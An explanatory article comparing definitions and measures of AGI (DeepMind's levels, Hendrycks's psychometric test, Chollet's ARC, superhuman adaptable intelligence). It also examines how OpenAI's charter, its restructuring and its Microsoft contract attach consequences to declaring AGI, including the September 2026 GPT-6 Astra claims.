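*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, provides a more practical scale that rates systems on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. (Morris and colleagues later renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional".) A system at any level can be narrow or general. The Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso system, whereas the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were general but only Emerging.

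This makes AGI a series of stages, so the question "has AGI arrived?" needs to specify a level. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six principles behind the scheme, some of which clarify points that the one-line licence left open. A system's level depends on what it can do, regardless of its internal workings. The tasks are cognitive, so a system doesn't need a body. A prototype that no customer has used could qualify, because the scheme considers potential rather than deployment.

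The scheme is less exact about breadth. A general system has to perform at the given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but there is no official list of tasks. Suppose a system beats 95 per cent of skilled adults on 80 tasks out of 100 and only 30 per cent of them on the other 20. If 75 tasks are a wide enough range, it is an Expert AGI. If the range has to include 90, the same system is only Emerging. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reduces the problem by also grading generality in steps, one of which is success across the majority of human cognitive domains.

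The comparison with "skilled adults" is also more demanding than it looks, because they are a different group for each task. A system that translates Finnish should be compared with people who know Finnish, and one that prepares accounts with people who can prepare accounts. No single person reaches the median of every such group, so a Competent AGI would be broader than any person alive, although "Competent" sounds average.

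### Tests of human cognitive ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI with one imaginary person, rather than with a different group for each task. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human cognition into broad abilities, each with many narrower ones. Psychologists derived the theory from a century of data on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten of the broad abilities, gave each 10 per cent of the total score, and set tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people. An AI that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

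| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

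These scores are out of date, but they show how the definition works. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, which the tests check by asking the model to recall things such as yesterday's conversation or a grocery list from an earlier session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this pattern "jagged". They also warn that a strength can hide a weakness. A model with a very large working memory can appear to remember a project by rereading all its notes in each session, until after weeks of work the notes no longer fit. The system from the last section, which had expert skills but no memory between sessions, could score at most 90, so it would not be AGI under this definition.

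The well-educated adult is an idealisation. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, not just someone with a degree. A historian who had forgotten calculus would lose two points and, if the threshold were applied to people, would not count as generally intelligent.

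They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Adding the scores up is also only one reasonable choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that one very low score greatly lowers the result. Within general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in culture. Its ordinary average is 80 per cent, but its geometric mean is 6.3 per cent, and that is above zero only because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system reaches 100, since either average is 100 only if every score is. But it would matter to a contract with a threshold of 90, because a system with nine perfect scores and a zero would meet the threshold with the ordinary average and fall far short with the geometric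 mean.

Aguilera Briones rates this family of definitions highly for its long-tested methods and precise reference class, but notes a different gap, which is that the definition does not require a system to act on its own or specify whether good answers to a tester's prompts are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skill and economic value. Their example for economic value is the iPhone, which has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent. They reserve "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

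As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The tests are descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders can arrive at different totals. Google DeepMind's follow-up to the Levels paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), similarly proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

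### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because anyone with enough data can buy it. A program that reaches a certain standard at chess after ten million games has the same skill as a child who gets there in two hundred, but the child learns far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks, and holding the standard to be reached fixed, his measure has the form

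$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the knowledge built into the system, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from that practice. A system gets little credit for playing chess well if the skill was built in or if it practised the exact positions in the test.

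Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea with puzzles meant to be new to everyone. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, and learn it just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, the version on which Astra's score depended so heavily on the software adapter, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. About 500 members of the public tried the environments, and for each level ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who finished it. Because this median excludes people who gave up, the players it is based on are somewhat better than the average volunteer.

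Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep outperforming machines on this measure, since even an AI that solved an environment might need much more exploration than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them in a compact notation of its own.

The result depends on treating an action as the unit of experience. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, which would have covered almost 1,500 attempts at a game at the rate ARC Prize paid its volunteers. Counting actions inside a game also leaves out everything the model learned in training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn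 better. A person who reads a book a week for sixty years reads about 3,000 books, while developers train language models on a large part of the internet. But a strict comparison would also count people's priors, including eyesight and a sense of how objects move, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet's formula has a place for both training and evolved priors, but nobody knows how to measure evolution's contribution in the same units as a training run.

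The economic definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet it despite failing several human cognitive tests, as long as those weaknesses did not affect its work, but whether a system qualifies depends heavily on which work one counts.

### Whether to drop the term

With so many measures in use, some researchers would rather give up the word. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that "general" is a mistake from the start, because people are not general. Evolution made humans good at what they needed for survival, and they do not notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. (One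 of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.)

The researchers who propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) require a useful definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they argue that each of the main definitions of AGI fails at least one of these tests. They consider definitions based on human ability inconsistent, because these call human ability general when it is not. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no finite system can be good at every task a computer can describe, and the economic definition impossible to assess, because the list of jobs keeps growing. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure SAI by how fast the system learns.

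Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

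That answer is correct about people, but it does not show that the word is inconsistent. A general hospital does not treat every disease, yet its name is not a contradiction. If "general" means "broad", a definition based on human breadth is arbitrary, as Goertzel admitted, but coherent. The objection to Legg and Hutter is weaker still. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average when all problems count equally. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more weight, and their formula scores every agent without requiring any of them to be good at everything.

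The definition of SAI is also incomplete. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", say how fast is fast enough, or specify which group of humans the system must exceed. Two companies that replaced "AGI" with "SAI" in their licence would have much the same dispute. SAI's advantage is that one can time how quickly a system learns a particular task, whereas a list of everything it can already do could never be complete.

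Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised systems will win because no single system will be best at both folding proteins and folding laundry. This is an empirical prediction, and recent products count against a simple version of it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes one model that lays out circuit boards, drafts tax returns and helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for broad systems that send each request to a specialised part of themselves. But if one product can contain those parts, their specialisation gives customers no reason to stop calling the product general.

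Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it is very poorly defined, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Defenders of the term AGI say it had a good meaning until people diluted it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to a *Nature* essay claiming that AI already had human-level intelligence. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Some later writers equated it with high scores on well-known benchmarks, and others with a share of paid work, often when they had commercial reasons to do so. If this history is right, the remedy is to hold anyone who claims AGI to the older standard.

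In its earliest known use, however, Gubrud's, "artificial general intelligence" meant machines that could replace people at work and in war, which is closer to the economic definition than to flexibility in new situations. The flexibility definition can still be defended without a single origin for the term, because people have a reason to ask whether a system copes with situations its developers did not prepare it for, and a word for systems that do is useful. In a contract, though, "robust" and "flexible" are as vague as "AGI".

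### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman said that people might one day look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created. He said he believed OpenAI had achieved AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

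On 6 September Huang wrote on the social network X, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived", and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its site in Texas "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia sells those chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, so Huang had an obvious interest in the claim, though that does not make him wrong.

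In March, more than five months before Astra came out, Kahn (2026) had already reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that Huang thought AGI had been achieved. If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra in September. Between the two statements, he called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

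The AGI Society found no definition in either man's statement, so on 10 September it compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which it has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The AGI Society found strong evidence on some dimensions. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested Astra on other dimensions. For the imitation game, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

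Several researchers rejected the declarations, for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He expects that there will never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe that Astra is AGI either, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Finding failures, or searching for a long time without finding any, would be evidence about Walsh's prediction, but no result for Astra could answer Johnson's objection. Johnson also asked which humans OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" refers to, and what a system must be smarter at. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using that phrase. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It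 had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this accusation but reaches the opposite conclusion and criticises Marcus. Marcus was one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but here he relied on a different standard, ten difficult tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed for a bet. Success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, and that critics keep raising the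 standard for AGI. The complaint is partly justified, since a well-educated adult could pass a fair test of a well-educated adult's abilities and still fail most of the ten tasks. But Huang could hardly make this complaint, because he had not committed to any standard.

### The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The table applies each definition to Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026. "Undecided" means the published evidence does not settle whether Astra meets the definition.

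| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Choice behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level of skill | Met | Breadth is enough, even if the work is poor |
| Universal intelligence | Undecided | The formula has no threshold, and the score depends on a programming language |
| Emerging AGI (level 1) | Met | The comparison is with unskilled people |
| Competent AGI (level 2) | Undecided | Nobody has fixed the range of tasks |
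| Well-educated adult, ten abilities | Undecided | Strength in one ability cannot make up for a gap in another |
| Human efficiency in learning, counting only practice on the new task | Met on ARC-AGI-3, undecided for other skills | Training costs nothing |
| Human efficiency in learning, counting training as well | Not met | The model's reading counts as practice, but human evolution does not |
| Most economically valuable work | Undecided | Someone has to decide which work is valuable |
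| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Not met | Physical tasks count |

Much older models would have received the same verdict in the first row. Agüera y Arcas believes that mastering language makes an unlimited set of tasks possible, and anyone who agrees has no reason to date AGI to September 2026. The last row is "not met" because nobody has shown that Astra can learn plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues' phrase "any task humans can do" presumably includes physical tasks, since they criticise a rival definition for leaving out ones such as walking.

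Benchmark results do not translate directly into the levels. Astra's 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 is a share of tasks, while "Competent" refers to a share of people. Astra would be above the line if the median skilled adult solved 60 per cent of the same tasks, but below it if that adult solved 85 per cent. To assign a level, evaluators would have to agree on the range of tasks and then test a representative group of skilled adults on all of them.

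The psychometric definition is the easiest to apply, because a grader could start on its ten sets of tasks now. Astra's most impressive results would add little to its score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra could not score higher there, even with near-perfect results on research-level problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to work out hidden rules from feedback, and the closest psychometric task, "adaptation", is worth one point out of 100. Storing long-term memories is worth ten. Astra can carry notes from one step of a game to the next, but that is much less than remembering a colleague's preferences a month later. If it still scored zero on memory storage, its total could not exceed 90.

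Astra thus did best on the ability that ARC Prize treats as central to AGI and Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a small part of it. If a licence had named either definition, the two companies would at least have known which test results to argue about. OpenAI did reach a firm decision on a narrower question. Before the release, it judged that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, meaning that the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Without having to settle whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

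## How OpenAI's charter defines AGI and what it attaches to the definition

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, is about a page long and sets out the principles by which the company pursues its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In it, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is about to build it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later used the charter's wording, which gave the definition financial consequences.

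### What the definition leaves open

An advantage of the definition is that people can apply it by looking only at what systems can do, without deciding whether machines think. It also suits a charity that worries about who will gain from AI, since that question becomes urgent once machines can do most of the work people are paid for. But nearly every word of the definition leaves something undecided.

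- *Highly autonomous.* A system might draft contracts all day but need a lawyer to approve each one. OpenAI doesn't specify how much supervision is too much.
- *Systems.* The plural could cover a collection of specialised programs, each of which does only one job.
- *Outperform.* A system may do better work than people, or do it faster or for less money. An expert system that costs a thousand times as much as a lawyer outperforms lawyers only if cost doesn't count.
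- *Humans.* The comparison could be with the average adult, with the people who now do the job, or with the best of them.
- *Most.* This presumably means more than half, but half of all hours worked and half of all wages paid are different amounts of work.
- *Economically valuable work.* Parents who look after their own children do valuable work without pay. Nothing in the wording excludes physical work, although many other definitions of AGI leave it out. The mix of work also changes, so the answer may depend on which year's economy one uses.

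A hypothetical economy with five kinds of work shows how much these choices matter. A new system outperforms people at the first three.

| Kind of work | Share of wages | Share of hours | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis | 30% | 22% | Yes |
| Software | 10% | 5% | Yes |
| Management | 10% | 6% | Yes |
| Care and teaching | 20% | 25% | No |
| Physical work | 30% | 42% | No |

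Measured by wages, the system covers exactly half of all work, which is not quite "most". If physical work doesn't count, the system covers 50 of the remaining 70 percentage points, or 71 per cent. Its shares are lower when measured by hours because the jobs it does well pay better. An hour of software work in this economy pays two and a half times as much as an hour of care or teaching.

Now suppose the system manages projects well only when a person approves its larger decisions. On a strict reading of "highly autonomous", its management work no longer counts, and the last row of the table below applies.

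| Reading of the definition | By wages | By hours |
|---|---|---|
| All work counts | 50% | 33% |
| Physical work doesn't count | 71% | 57% |
| Physical work doesn't count, and strict autonomy rules out management | 57% | 47% |

Three of the six figures are above half, although all six describe the same system. A company could leave out physical work and count wages if it wanted to announce AGI, or include all work and count hours if it wanted to postpone the announcement.

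The choice of year can also reverse the answer. Suppose the system becomes cheap, and pay for the three kinds of work it does well falls by half while other pay stays the same. Those three now account for 25 points out of 75, so the system's success has reduced the share of work it covers, measured by wages, from half to a third. Using the wages of a fixed year, such as 2018, would prevent this, but the measure would then ignore any kind of work that people took up later.

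OpenAI has also varied its wording. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*, the company's definition refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, which a collection of specialised programs might not satisfy. An older version of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. An AI adviser that was generally smarter than humans but needed constant supervision might meet that definition but not the charter's.

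These gaps do little harm to the mission. OpenAI can try to make AGI benefit everyone without knowing when AGI arrives, just as a charity can fight poverty without an agreed poverty line. The gaps matter once someone has to act because AGI has arrived or is close.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what would normally trigger the promise.

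Two laboratories that are nearly level both have a reason to shorten their safety tests, because a month's delay could put either of them behind. If one joins the other, the leader can slow down without that risk. OpenAI (2019) restated the promise as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors then received less money or none.

A forecast triggers this promise. The one-line licence ends when AGI exists, whereas OpenAI would have to act up to two years earlier, because by the time AGI exists it is too late to slow the race. But nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made. Two careful analysts might put the same rival's chance of success at 40 and 60 per cent, and OpenAI would have to stop under the second estimate but not the first. If OpenAI did stop and two years then passed without AGI, the forecast might still have been reasonable, because an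 event with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen two times in five.

Every gap in the definition also makes the forecast ambiguous, so whether a rival is within two years of AGI may depend mostly on what the forecaster takes AGI to mean.

The typical condition could also fail in the kind of race that OpenAI feared. Suppose three careful rivals each have a 30 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

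$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66,$$

so AGI is more likely than not to arrive soon, but no single project has a better-than-even chance. OpenAI would not have to assist any of them. It could decide to do so anyway, because it offered the condition only as a typical one, but that freedom also makes the promise easier to avoid.

The charter doesn't say who decides whether the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, how close it is to AGI, or whether it is ahead of OpenAI. In practice, OpenAI would make these judgements without seeing all of the rival's unreleased work. It also has strong reasons to think that it is ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's governance, reports that Sam Altman predicted OpenAI would have AGI, by his own standard, running internally before 2027. If he was right, a rival would have had to be even closer to AGI for the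 promise to apply.

Anyone at OpenAI who did not want to stop could cite another principle in the charter, that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. OpenAI (2025) quoted this principle in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, while defending plans to change its corporate structure. But the charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI, so OpenAI does not have to build it first. The charter has no rule for choosing between the two principles when they conflict.

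### What force a charter has

American lawyers often call a company's *certificate of incorporation* its "charter", but OpenAI's charter is a different document. Founders file a certificate with a state to create a corporation. It sets out the corporation's purpose and powers, and a court can stop directors who exceed them. Changing it takes a formal procedure and another public filing. According to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, the certificate that created OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 specifies that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

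A contract, however, binds only the people who sign it. They can enforce it against one another but can also agree to change it or let it lapse, and outsiders usually have no say.

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles on a website, and by itself it gives nobody a right to sue. A regulator might use it as evidence of what a charity told its donors and staff. To make it binding, OpenAI had to refer to it in another document that has legal force.

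OpenAI did this in 2019, when it created a company called OpenAI LP to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment in the first round. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's operating agreement, which gave the mission and the charter's principles precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". An investor who lost money because OpenAI had stopped competing with a rival and helped it would therefore have had little basis for a complaint, but the rival could not have demanded that help because it had signed no agreement.

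Under the rules in the 2019 announcement, only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in the company, and those members could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The announcement does not mention any ruling on whether AGI had arrived. By 2023, OpenAI's position was that the nonprofit's six-member board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", according to VentureBeat. Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the board as still having this power in September 2025.

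OpenAI's structure thus made the board responsible for deciding whether the company's own technology was AGI, which is a different question from whether a rival was within two years of building it. The directors would have had to choose which work to count and how to weight it, and under the contract their choices would have mattered more than anyone else's. Their ruling could have removed a system from Microsoft's licence, but no regulator or competitor would have had to accept it. VentureBeat therefore overstates their power when it asks what it means for half a dozen people to decide this for OpenAI "and therefore, the world".

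### What the 2025 restructuring kept

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which can make unlimited profits for its shareholders but must also pursue a stated public benefit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that, under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". OpenAI had first proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. The two officials obtained a series of commitments in return for not objecting to the revised plan.

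The foundation kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company has the same mission as the foundation. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

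OpenAI's restructuring ended the nonprofit's general control over AGI. In 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) finds that the foundation now has no right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety and the appointment of directors. This is a loss even if those powers work well, because the nonprofit could previously have decided not to sell a perfectly safe AGI on the grounds that another arrangement would benefit humanity more. A safety committee has no obvious grounds for making that decision.

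One advantage of the remaining powers is that nobody has to define AGI to use them. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI does not define the term. Its safety provisions refer to "AI and of AGI" together, so the duties are the same whether or not a system is AGI. The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays.

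The committee's ability to act independently is less certain. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they have duties to shareholders. According to the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), the number who serve only the foundation rose to two out of eleven when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was appointed in September 2026.

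California's and Delaware's agreements both refer to the charter, but in different words. California's says the company "will publish" the charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out the mission. If the company published the charter but ignored it, it would arguably keep the first part of that commitment and break the second. Delaware's wording is stronger because it commits the company to using the principles. Not For Private Gain notes that an attorney in Delaware's office called the charter "one of the key concessions".

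Not For Private Gain regards this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but adds that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not there. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had recommended using the certificate to define safe and beneficial AGI, because commitments there are public and durable. OpenAI needs the foundation's approval to change the mission in the certificate and must give California 21 days' notice. The list of changes that require this notice does not include changes to the OpenAI Charter.

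An attorney general who thought OpenAI was breaking the promise could still try to enforce the agreement. In California, the case would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a particular rival was safety-conscious, was ahead of OpenAI and was probably less than two years from building AGI. The judge would have no agreed test for any of this, and the charter leaves the details to later negotiation.

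### Altman's principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 26 April 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it does not define AGI or repeat the charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. The nearest equivalent is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This expectation has no condition like the charter's two-year forecast, and it would not require OpenAI to stop competing.

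Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes further than the evidence. Altman did not withdraw the charter. It was still on OpenAI's website, with the promise intact, when Not For Private Gain checked in September, and the agreements with the attorneys general still refer to it. But OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the promise, and the group asked it to explain in its first annual report how it had prepared to keep that promise.

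There is a case for replacing the promise. If every careful laboratory joined the leader, one project would control AGI, which conflicts with Altman's first principle of resisting the concentration of power in a few hands. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI favours a market in which many developers can succeed, and proposes that all of them be required to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. These common rules would slow everyone down without requiring anyone to drop out or to judge which competitor deserved help.

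But those rules do not exist yet. In the same essay, OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. This is close to the situation that worried the charter's drafters in 2018. OpenAI could at least carry out the promise to stop and assist without first getting the whole industry to agree.

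### The reported agreement between Google and DeepMind

DeepMind planned for control of AGI before OpenAI did. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2019 in *1843*, *The Economist*'s sister magazine, that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" around the time of the sale. An unnamed source told him that the agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said that DeepMind's three founders were on the board.

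If the report is accurate, this agreement named in advance who would be in charge, which the stop-and-assist promise leaves open. Because it was a contract between the two companies, it could have been legally binding without being in anyone's certificate of incorporation. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of AI companies' legal structures, classes Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. DeepMind therefore had no charitable owner that an attorney general could hold to a mission, and any special control over AGI would have had to come from a contract like this one.

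Much about the agreement is unconfirmed. Hodson's account relies on anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it. The account does not establish how the agreement defined AGI or who would decide that DeepMind had built it. If a panel would receive control only once AGI existed, and Google had the right to decide whether it did, Google could delay the transfer indefinitely.

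It is also unclear whether the agreement is still in force. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Those talks concerned the whole laboratory, so a narrower agreement about AGI could have survived their failure. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. If the agreement survived, someone would have to decide which of the combined laboratory's systems count as DeepMind's technology.

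## How the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft was written, rewritten and dropped

OpenAI and Microsoft tried several ways of deciding when AGI would count as achieved. In 2019 they used the wording of OpenAI's charter, in 2023 they reportedly added a profit threshold, and in 2025 they agreed that outside experts would check any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI trigger with dates and a cap on payments. They published only part of this, so the table gives the source of each version.

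| Version | Criterion | Decider | What AGI would change | End date without AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, almost word for word | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI | None made public | Trial exhibit for the definition, OpenAI and the press for the decider |
| 2023 | Adds "sufficient AGI", the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI claims it, Microsoft approves | Unclear from press accounts | None made public | Press reports |
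| October 2025 | AGI, with no definition in the announcement | OpenAI declares it, an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusivity, its revenue share and some research rights end | 2030 for research rights, 2032 for models and products | The companies' announcement |
| April 2026 | None | None | Nothing | 2030 for payments, 2032 for the licence | The announcement, by inference, and a later remark by OpenAI's president |

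### The 2019 agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion, in return for exclusive cloud business and a commercial licence. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, identifies this phrase as the first public sign of the clause.

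The contract stayed private until the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, when it became a 36-page public exhibit. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The drafters took this wording from the charter, changing the plural "systems" to the singular. They left the gaps in the charter's definition, and a commercial licence now depended on how those gaps were filled.

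OpenAI said publicly in 2023 that its board would decide whether AGI had been reached. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, likewise reports that under the terms before October 2025, a declaration of AGI by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and a Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights".

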